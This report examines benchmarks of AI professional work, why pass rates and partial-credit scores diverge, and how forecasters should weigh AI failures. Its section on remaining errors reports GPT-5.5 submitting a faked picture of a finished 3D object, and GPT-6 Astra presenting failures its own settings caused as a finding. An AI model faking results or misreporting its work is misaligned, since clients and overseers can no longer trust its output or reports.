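| Epoch's own work | Regular work at Epoch | Epoch, using its rubric for employees | 65% of the rubric, no task passed (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | October 2026 |
| Epoch's own work | Regular work at Epoch | Epoch, using its standard for employees | About 82%, no task passed (Fable 5.2) | November 2026 |
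| Remote Labor Index | Finished projects from Upwork | Human judges; at least as good as the freelancer's work | 2.5% (Manus) | October 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | The same | The same | 16.1% (Fable 5) | July 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | The same | The same | 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | November 2026 |
| GDPval | Written by experts in 44 occupations | Human experts; better than the professional's work or a tie | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | February 2026 |
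| APEX-Agents | Written by bankers, consultants and lawyers | AI judge, using a rubric | 30% (Opus 4.6) | February 2026 |

Agents' Last Exam is another broad test of professional tasks, divided into tiers of difficulty. In June 2026, scores on its hardest tier were close to zero.

GDPx, which the research company SemiAnalysis released in November, is deliberately narrower. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that it was a mistake to choose the fields in GDPval and Agents' Last Exam by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. They left out industries such as government and real estate because many tasks are not worth the price of a frontier model. Their 206 tasks cover 11 fields in which they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. Fourteen specialist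 suppliers helped write the tasks.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, although Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering. That same month, it scored 17 points below Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. Both results can be right, since Astra may be better at the scientific and financial work in GDPx, and Fable at Epoch's mix of design, research and writing. Anyone naming the best model for professional work therefore has to specify the profession.

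### Why the scores are so far apart

An AI's score depends heavily on how its work is graded. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an AI meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. With partial credit, it scores 65% on average. If it has to meet all ten to pass, its chance of passing is 0.65^10, or about 1.3%.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Score with partial credit | Tasks with all ten requirements met |
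|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 1% |
| 70% | 70% | 3% |
| 82% | 82% | 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% |

The share of requirements that AI meets can therefore be much higher than the share of tasks it completes in full. On AA-Briefcase, another benchmark of professional work, AI met all the criteria on only 3% of tasks. In the example, a 3% rate corresponds to meeting 70% of the individual requirements, which is close to what the leaders achieved at Epoch in October.

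In real work, whether an AI meets one requirement is not independent of whether it meets the others. An average score of 82% with no completed task means that every piece of work had something wrong with it. If the mistakes had been concentrated in a few tasks that the AI did not understand, it would have completed the others. The most likely explanation is that each of Epoch's tasks contains at least one requirement that current models rarely meet. If so, models could meet more and more of the other requirements for some time before they pass many tasks, and a single improvement could then let them pass several at once.

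In February, the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. How the tests are graded does not explain this gap, because both use people to compare the AI's work with a professional's, and both count a tie as a success.

Brand and Burnham give two reasons why AI does worse on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects than on GDPval. The freelance projects take about four times as long, and most of them produce something to look at or listen to, while GDPval mainly involves research and writing. One freelance project, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, took 60 hours. Models are weaker with images, video and sound than with text. This second reason is probably more important, because according to 新智元, the Remote Labor Index did not show the pattern familiar from programming tests, in which AI does worse on tasks that take people longer.

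Software may also have widened the gap. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on the Linux computers that the agents used, so the agents had to use free substitutes. In one version of the harness, agents made videos with a separate Google model that was bad at drawing text, so a company logo could come out garbled regardless of what the agent had planned. A freelancer with the usual tools would not have had either problem.

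The tests also differ in how much an AI has to find out for itself. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply the relevant files and almost nothing else. APEX-Agents places them among duplicates, half-finished work and documents about other clients, which is closer to a real office. But this clutter is artificial, and Brand and Burnham can't say how realistic it is. They also suspect that the harness limited the models' performance, because it required them to manage 79 tools when writing ordinary code would often have been simpler.

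In all three tests, the AI works alone from one set of instructions and can't ask questions. This makes the tests harder than real work, where a freelancer who was unsure how the earbuds should open would message the client. The AI has to guess, and a wrong guess may lose it the whole project. But the tests are also easier in one way, because the person who wrote the instructions has already worked out what the client wants. Scheduling assistants have most of their trouble working that out.

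Scores also depend on which tasks a test includes. APEX-Agents used language models to make its tasks harder, so models may score lower on it than they would on a typical week of a banker's work. A low score on a tier reserved for the hardest tasks, as in Agents' Last Exam, is even weaker evidence about routine work.

The Remote Labor Index has a different bias, towards design and multimedia, because a project could enter only if judges could assess the result by looking or listening. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes the projects as designed to be representative of real remote work across the economy. But that work also includes customer support, bookkeeping and management, and an automation rate of 41.3% on the index is not an estimate of how well AI would do them.

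### What a high score would show

Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index to correlate with real usefulness. They do not think that even a near-perfect score would mean AI could take over the professions involved, because someone would still have to decide what needs doing, collect the material, explain the task and check the answer. They compare this to software engineering, where agents now write much of the code and programmers spend more of their time giving instructions and reviewing the results.

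GDPval has provided a small test of this view. By February AI had overtaken the human professionals on it, but Epoch's account of Ho's trial notes that the economic effects remained muted. There had been little time to look for effects, but anyone who had taken the benchmark as a measure of how many jobs AI could do would have expected more visible ones. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* cites the organisation's polling, in which people who used AI at work mostly used it for only part of a task.

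A moderate score is also worth less when someone must be paid to check the work. A project in the Remote Labor Index earned its freelancer $600 on average. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every attempt in July, each good result would have cost about $930 at its success rate of 16.1%, before anyone was paid to pick out the good ones. A good result from Opus 4.8 would have cost about $600. These are upper limits, because many attempts may have cost less than the maximum. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same $150 per attempt would bring the cost of a good result down to about $360. AI work can therefore become worth buying quite suddenly, even while the AI still fails more often than it succeeds.

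A high score is useful evidence of general capability mainly for its breadth. A single model that matched professionals in most of the 44 occupations in GDPval, with no special preparation for any of them, would meet a large part of the definition that Morris and colleagues use. That result would not show that the model could learn an unfamiliar job, since the tasks come from fields with a great deal of written material. It also would not show that the model could hold a job for a year, since each task starts afresh and ends when the AI hands in a file.

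### How fast the scores are rising

On the Remote Labor Index, the best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year, doubling about every three months. It rose by less than two percentage points a month up to July and by about six points a month from July to November. The harness and budgets also changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better models. The doubling has to end soon, because one more would take the rate to 83% and a second would exceed 100%.

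In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgements from experienced workers on how well AI did over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's list of occupations. They found mostly a "rising tide", with gradual gains across many kinds of work, rather than "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters one narrow group of tasks without improving at the rest.

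The two patterns may describe the same progress. In the example with ten requirements, an AI that steadily improves from meeting 70% of them to 90% goes from passing 3% of tasks to passing 35%. A client who accepts only finished work would see a breakthrough, while a worker rating the quality of each answer would see gradual improvement. The tasks also differ, because the workers judged only text, while the freelance projects involve a lot of images and sound, where AI started much further behind.

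A low pass rate is a poor guide for forecasters to how far away success is. If a system passes 3% of tasks, its failed work may be nearly good enough or hopeless. Partial credit helps distinguish these cases, so a test that reports both the pass rate and partial credit is more useful than one that reports only one of them.

Agents have also improved quickly at using a computer through its screen since the trouble with copying text in February. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of work in ordinary desktop software, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Ho had expected agents to get further with his publishing task by the end of 2026 but to be very slow. Forty minutes per task is slow, although Ho himself needed two hours for the publishing task.

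Improvement has been least visible in Epoch's measure, the number of complete tasks that meet the standard for an employee. Apart from the chart, no tasks met that standard in October or November. This is consistent with the low probabilities Ho gave for 2026, although the larger test used different tasks from the ones he forecast.

### What still goes wrong

AI agents' errors in 2025 were often obvious. On the Remote Labor Index, judges attributed 45.6% of the first agents' failures to poor quality and 35.7% to incomplete or malformed work. A client would notice a missing file or a video that stopped halfway before judging the quality of the work.

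Some of the later errors take an expert to find. In one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their answers so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a main finding about what the models could do. The code ran and the numbers were real, but Astra's own mistake had caused the failures, and a reader who saw only the report might well have believed the finding.

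Fable 5.1 made a different kind of mistake with a graphic. Epoch gave it many examples of the house style, but it produced a chart too crowded to take in. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. Epoch rejected Fable's chart, which may have been accurate but left too little out. The examples illustrated how selective to be, but no instruction stated it, much like the unstated constraints in board design.

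Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models did best at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worst at tasks that depended on judgement. Openly available models struggled even with the well-defined work. In November, Hong found that models working on research tasks reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

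That last weakness may help explain the others, because a worker who can't tell that a draft is poor has no reason to revise it. Mollick saw the same weakness when Fable 5.2 accepted a literature course that no student would have enjoyed. The Remote Labor Index measured it more directly by trying to replace its human judges with AI. The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but were far too generous, giving GPT-5.5 a score nearly three times too high and Opus 4.8 one about two and a half times too high. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of the finished object. A judge could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.

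Yet the index's own harness used an AI critic, which the Center for AI Safety credits with turning extra spending into better work. An AI can therefore help improve a draft by finding some of its faults, even if it can't reliably tell when none are left. Until models can do that, someone who knows the work has to check every file before it goes to the client.

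## Why can a system solve hard problems and fail at routine ones?

Most explanations of AI's unevenness start from differences between tasks other than difficulty. For example, a computer can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but judging whether a graphic for Epoch's website is uncluttered takes a person with some taste. A mathematician can also state the hypothesis in a paragraph, and failed attempts at a proof do no harm if a later one works. Forecasters need to know which explanation applies, because some imply that a failure will end soon and others that it will last. Some also attribute the failure to a lack of general ability, and others only to a lack of practice or information.

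### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers and intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He attributed this to evolution. Animals' brains contain up to a billion years of experience of sensing the world and surviving in it, so people see and move very well without noticing. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it seems hard because people are not yet good at it. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* gives multiplication as an extreme case. A cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in one second than a person could in a lifetime.

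A skill's evolutionary age can't be the whole explanation. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) pointed out that communication is also an ancient skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argues that evolution needs both a long time and strong selection pressure to improve a skill. According to Erdil, seeing and walking feel easy because people tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, and nearly everyone sees and walks about equally well.

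On this basis, Erdil predicted in December 2024 that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, and arts such as novel-writing before the work of plumbers, surgeons and car mechanics. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 fit that order, and so do recent tests of vision and handling objects. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 visual questions, such as how many separate regions a picture contains. In July the best model, GPT-5.5, answered 10.6% correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford figures in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

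Critics reply that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox on a fair sample of tasks. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that AI researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so difficulty appears to be reversed. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* attributes the same bias to memory, since people remember the surprising cases. This objection defeats the broad claim that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. It is weaker against the narrower claim that seeing and moving are hard for machines, but that claim is a poor guide to when machines will improve at them. Computers became much better at recognising objects around 2012, although vision evolved very early and Moravec's explanation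 implies that such old skills should be among the hardest to automate.

The paradox also doesn't explain the failures that started this argument. Humans didn't evolve to make rotas or route circuit boards, which are newer activities than mathematics. At most, the paradox explains failures at parts of those jobs, such as seeing where there is room on a board.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

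The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." A driver can turn across traffic, for example, but may not be able to list the rules for it. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane based a theory of automation on this idea of tacit knowledge. Computers followed explicit rules, so they could take over only the tasks whose rules somebody could write down.

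The theory produced some poor forecasts. Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, lists tasks that Autor and others had thought hard to automate, including driving, taking orders in restaurants and identifying a bird from a glimpse. An early driverless car appeared two years after the paper that mentioned driving, and products for the other two tasks appeared in the same year as the papers that mentioned them.

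Autor's explanation was that computers had begun to work out people's unspoken rules from examples. Susskind thinks this doesn't go far enough, because a machine need not follow human rules at all. Deep Blue did not play chess the way Kasparov did. A system that matched dermatologists at spotting skin cancer looked for patterns in 129,450 past cases, more than a doctor could review in a lifetime. The restaurants gave customers tablets, which removed the need for a waiter's skill, much as Calendly avoided the hard part of arranging a meeting.

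Susskind's reply works best where there are many recorded results to learn from. Photographs of skin come with diagnoses, for example, but few clients keep a record of every design they disliked and why. If Susskind is right, a system should stop failing at a task once somebody collects enough examples or finds a different way to do it.

Many unstated constraints are ones people could easily state, so they are not tacit in Polanyi's sense. An engineer could explain that two USB traces belong together, and a planner could say when the machine operator goes home, but neither has done so. A system can learn these constraints only by looking for them or asking about them, and current agents are weak at both.

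*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested this with 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and personal details from an earlier report. A new email may change the claim halfway through, and the agent should ask the user if the evidence is incomplete. In June the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% with partial credit. Agents did worst where they had to recover information that the instructions left out, keep track of many items, resolve contradictions or notice changes. (OpenAI's September figure of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra probably gives partial credit. GPT-5.5 had scored 49.5% on that measure in June, but only 13% on complete tasks.)

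### Practice with automatic checks

Even when nobody can explain how to do a task, a machine can learn it if a computer can score the results. This is how developers train language models on mathematics and programming:

1. The model attempts a problem, often several times.
2. A program gives each attempt a score of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. Training software adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely.
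4. The cycle repeats over thousands of problems or more.

A proof checker can score proofs, and a set of tests can score a computer program. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that such scores capture only a narrow part of quality and leave out tone and style. For those, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. That works for preferences that many people share, but a particular client might react to only ten drafts before losing patience, which is far too few for this kind of training.

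Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that a task must be repeatable, or "grindable", as well as automatically checkable for a model to learn it through practice. Anyone can tell whether an online order went through, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page, so developers have to build copies of the websites first. Nobody can build a copy of a court case or a new business, and the result may take years to arrive. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* argues that a pass or fail gives roughly one bit of information, so a model practising on month-long projects would learn about one bit from each.

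Building practice tasks is itself becoming automatic. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a system that writes a task, a starting state E₀, a finished state E* and a checking program R, and requires that

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1.

When a task involves booking a meeting, the check must fail on the untouched calendar and pass on one with the right booking. A second stage then screens for checks that accept wrong results, because a model will learn whatever the check rewards. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the check covers only the places along the way, a driving route will pass too.

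If a system fails at a task because it lacked practice, and the task can be repeated and reliably checked, the failure should end soon after somebody builds practice tasks for it. Patel expected computer use to improve quickly once AI could copy whole applications. GPT-6 Astra's gain in September fits that expectation, though it may have had other causes.

### Whether practice carries over

According to Patel, AI companies are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general problem-solver that can handle jobs it never practised. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a small scale. They trained copies of a four-billion-parameter language model, tiny by current standards, on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies practised competition mathematics scored by an automatic check, while others practised open-ended conversation scored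 by a reward model. The table shows their scores in percent.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training a model on mathematics improved its programming as much as training it on conversation did, although the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming. Mathematics training improved conversation less than conversation training did, producing 45% of the gain on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers from a wider range of subjects, did not close this gap. It scored about the same as the mathematics-trained model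 on both conversation tests.

Skills therefore do transfer, but only partly, at least in small models. An AI judge marked the conversation tests, and each question needed only a single reply, so the results are weak evidence about whether practice on proofs would help a model run a ward's rota for a month.

*RLPR* (2025) tries to train models without a program that checks their answers. It scores each attempt by the probability the model assigns to a known good answer after its own reasoning. This extends training to more subjects, but somebody still has to supply the good answer, and a designer may not have one until the client approves the work.

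### What developers choose to practise

A model may fail at a job because nobody thought training it for that job was worth the cost. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. There could be no such environment for making staff rotas only because banks pay more than hospital wards. If so, the failure should end within months of somebody paying for the practice, and it is weak evidence of what the system could learn.

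But people can use this explanation to excuse almost any failure after the fact, so it is testable only when someone names the skill and the training beforehand. It also implies a weakness in the models, because, as Patel observed, people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. If models learned nearly as people do, companies would have little reason to build in so many skills beforehand.

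Defenders reply that slow learning hardly matters during training, since a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. That is a good argument about how soon machines will take over paid work, but a weaker one about general capability, especially under Chollet's definition, which counts how much experience a system needs. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times more. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If Sutskever is right, many seemingly unrelated failures may have a single cause, which training on each job would hide but not remove.

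### Learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel described spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. The models were mediocre at tasks that should have suited them, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. His human editors also had faults at first, but they noticed small things and improved. A model could improve during a session after Patel rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but it lost the improvement when the session ended.

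Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, a method that would not produce a good player even with better notes. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and the same odds that it would learn any office job as easily as a person by 2032.

One reply is that good enough notes could work for most jobs. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes combining a very long working memory with careful summaries and detailed documentation. This should work well for facts, such as who can't work on Tuesdays, but it's less clear that it would work for taste or the reasons behind decisions. Patel found that Claude Code, after summarising a long session, would sometimes undo an improvement because the summary had left out why it was made.

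Anthropic's researchers were more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem was probably easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. Patel still regarded the problem as open in June 2026, but he outlined how it might be solved. An AI system would work alongside someone for a week, and if the user approved the work, training would build the lessons into the model. One method, which needs no automatic check, unlike practice on proofs, trains the original model to make the same predictions as a copy that still has the whole week in its context.

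Some older evidence supports Patel's view that people gain more than AI systems do from extra time on a task. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research work, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the agents. These results come from a 2025 Stanford report, so they describe systems well behind the current ones.

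If weak learning is the main cause, failures should persist in jobs that require knowledge of a particular workplace, however many benchmarks the models master. Once developers find a way to improve learning, failures should quickly become less common across many occupations.

### How small errors add up

Routine work often consists of many easy steps, and a small chance of error at each step can add up to a large chance of failing the whole job. Suppose a job has 50 steps, errors are independent, and any uncorrected error spoils the result. A worker who gets each step right 98% of the time has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of finishing correctly. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 95%.

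Catching errors makes a large difference. If a worker notices and fixes a share c of its errors, the chance that a step leaves an uncorrected error falls from e to e × (1 − c).

| Success per step | Errors caught and fixed | Chance of finishing 50 steps correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | None | 36% |
| 98% | Half | 61% |
| 98% | 90% | 90% |
| 99.9% | None | 95% |
| 95% | 95% | 88% |

The last row describes a worker who makes more than twice as many mistakes as the one in the first row but notices nearly all of them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people have this advantage even over machines that are better at each step, because people monitor their own work and can recover from mistakes. Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that current systems often lack this advantage.

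A model can produce a proof of 17 million lines and still botch an expense claim partly because expense claims have no equivalent of Lean, the proof checker. Lean rejects an invalid step, so the model can try again before the mistake affects later steps. The standard of success also differs. Mathematicians were astonished when OpenAI published results on fewer than a tenth of the roughly 4,000 problems it gave its model, but a payroll clerk who paid only a tenth of the staff correctly would be failing at the job.

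Measured success rates fall as tasks get longer, but the simple model of independent errors doesn't fit them exactly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best models of 2025 completed half of software tasks that took a person 2.5 hours. If errors came at a steady rate, those models would have completed 80% of tasks lasting about 48 minutes and 33% of tasks lasting four hours. They actually reached 80% only on tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, and fell below 25% at four hours. Some short tasks must contain something the models can't do, and long tasks are probably harder as well as longer. *OSWorld 2.0* also reports failures on short tasks. Two leading agents completed only 20 to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, and none over 163 minutes.

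Where reliability is the problem, a small improvement at each step can therefore end a failure quite suddenly.

### Whether human difficulty is still a guide

Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models tended to do worse on questions that people found harder, but were not reliable enough at any level of difficulty for users to trust their answers completely. Newer models had improved mainly on hard questions and still failed some easy ones. The study tested models that are now several generations old.

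In 2025, software tasks that were harder for people were still generally harder for AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, found that the time a task takes a person accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success across tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents also tended to fail more often on computer tasks that take people longer, though they failed most of even the shortest ones.

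On written exams, however, models rarely pass the hard questions and fail the easy ones. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models with students on four exams. Of the third of questions that students found easiest, at most 1.3% were hard for most models. The correlation between what was hard for students and what was hard for models ranged from 0.13 on a medical licensing exam to 0.39 on school mathematics, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty. The medical figure is less informative because nearly all the models answered three-quarters of the questions correctly, which left little difference in difficulty to rank.

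Failures at routine tasks are more common when the input is messy. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that how closely human markers agreed did not predict how well models marked children's short answers. One likely reason is children's spelling, which teachers hardly notice but which can confuse a model. How hard people find a task is most useful for comparing tasks of the same kind, and is a poor basis for predicting that a system that can prove theorems can also mark homework.

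### Finding the cause of a particular failure

The fact that a system failed is consistent with nearly all of these explanations. Distinguishing between them requires changing the conditions and running the task again. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) does this with elementary tasks to test whether models lack an ability or just use it inconsistently. A model that succeeds on seven out of ten attempts has a different problem from one that never succeeds.

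| Change in conditions | Likely cause if the system then succeeds | What the original failure implied about general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a missing rule or file | Missing information | Little, unless the system could have found it or asked |
| Run the same task several times | Inconsistency | The ability exists but isn't dependable |
| Give it a checking program | Weak monitoring of its own work | A real weakness, and one likely to affect many jobs |
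| Give it the instruction and corrections that a trainee gets | Inexperience | Very little, since people need these too |
| Train it on thousands of examples | Lack of practice | Slow learning, which matters most under Chollet's definition |

If none of these changes helps, a lack of general ability becomes much more plausible, though a narrower weakness such as poor vision could also be responsible. Failures on several unrelated jobs would help distinguish the two, because a system that can't read a crowded diagram may still write good contracts, while one that can't learn from correction should struggle in almost any workplace.

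## How far should a failure move a forecast?

A failure should move a forecast a long way only if a general system would probably have succeeded under the same conditions. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how far. People who disagree about AI mostly disagree about the numbers to put into the formula, especially how often a general system would fail for reasons unrelated to its capability.

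### One unusable rota

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that a new AI system is general, in the sense that it could match trained practitioners at most kinds of office work. A hospital asks it for a staff rota and gets something unusable. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of this failure if the system is general, divided by its probability if it isn't. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers here are illustrative. A general system might fail 30% of the time, perhaps because nobody told it that one nurse can't work nights, while a system that isn't general might fail 90% of the time. The ratio is then 0.3/0.9, or one third, so even odds that the system is general become 1 to 3, and the probability falls from 50% to 25%.

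If the hospital had given the system everything a human planner has, including the opportunity to ask questions, a general system would rarely have failed. If we put the probability of such a failure at 0.05 instead of 0.3, the same bad rota lowers the probability that the system is general to about 5%.

A famous victory can be much weaker evidence about general capability than a failure at ordinary work. If a system built to play one board game beats the world champion, the win does little to show that the system is general, because both a general system and a narrow one designed for that game would probably have won.

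| Result | Probability if general | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Chance it is general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad rota, conditions unclear | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Bad rota, fair test | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 5% |
| Good rota, conditions unclear | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 88% |
| Win by a purpose-built system | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 54% |

When the conditions are unclear, a good rota changes the forecast more than a bad one, because a bad rota has more possible explanations. An optimist might say that a general system would fail such a careless test 60% of the time, in which case a bad rota lowers the chance that the system is general only from 50% to 40%. The 0.9 chance that a system without general capability would fail is also open to dispute, because it depends on how closely success at rotas tracks success at other work. The result also depends on the starting point. Someone who began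 at 90% ends at 75% after the first bad rota, and someone who began at 10% ends below 4%.

### Five failures with one cause

Suppose the same system also botches a circuit board, an expense claim, a chart and a price quotation. If the five failures are independent, the forecaster multiplies the odds by one third five times. The odds become 1 to 243, and the chance that the system is general is about 0.4%.

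But perhaps all five jobs failed because the harness deleted the system's notes after every step. In that case, the other four failures were bound to follow the first, so they add no evidence once the forecaster has counted it, and the chance stays at about 25%.

Even a small chance that failures share a cause makes a large difference to the forecast. Suppose a general system still fails each task 30% of the time, but 5 of those 30 percentage points come from a hidden fault that would make it fail every task. After five failures in a row, the chance that the system is general is then about 8%, roughly twenty times what it would be if the failures were independent.

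Something similar happened in July 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet co-founded, had launched it in March. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous" in a model so good at other things. The model had failed at dozens of different games, and each failure looked like a separate piece of evidence.

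Later that month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the trouble to memory. The official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with summaries. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

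If a general system would fail 80% of such tests with its reasoning erased, a failure lowers the forecaster's estimate of the chance that the system is general only from 50% to 47%. But the score of 38.3% was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester, so lost memory did not explain the whole shortfall.

Poor perception may be another shared cause. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) proposes that perception, not planning, determines results on these games. The benchmark's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), offers evidence against this. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% when researchers gave it a hand-built strategy, so it could evidently read that game's screen, though this doesn't show that it could read the others.

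Failures that share a cause can still be strong evidence that a system isn't general. If the system failed all five jobs because it can't learn from correction, the failures count as only one piece of evidence, but a strong one, since a general system would hardly ever have that weakness.

### Collections of striking cases

The calculation also assumes that the forecaster would have heard about the result either way. A critic might instead try the system on 20 tasks and publish five failures. If the tasks are independent, then with the first set of inputs a general system fails at least five of the 20 about 76% of the time, and one that isn't general almost always does. The five published failures should therefore lower the chance that the system is general from 50% to only 43%. A reader who thought they were the whole record would put it at 0.4%. If the other 15 attempts were successes,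 the full record would be overwhelming evidence that the system is general.

An enthusiast can mislead in the same way by posting only successes. A system that isn't general succeeds at about one task in ten, so anyone who tries 100 tasks will almost certainly find five successes to post. Those five posts leave the chance that the system is general at about 51%. It therefore helps to know how many tasks were tried. OpenAI's 372 mathematical results, for example, came from roughly 4,000 problems.

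Benchmark designers also select their cases. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Models scored below 1% at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 partly because of this design goal. The same score on randomly chosen puzzles would have been stronger evidence about their general capability.

Selection effects favoured successes when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI announced that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%, and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses, although TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complained that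 enthusiasts got to try Astra early and sceptics did not, so the first published examples came from people inclined to be impressed.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to interpret failures by minds unlike their own. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends borrowing one of their main distinctions. Competence is what a system knows or is able to do, and performance is what it does when tested. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

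Babies dropping their toys is weak evidence that they know nothing about gravity, because clumsy hands would produce the same behaviour. Researchers avoided this problem by showing babies puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating ones, apparently because they had expected them to fall.

Removing the obstacle can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers brought up a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This was much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language, just as a bad rota is better evidence of inability after a fair test.

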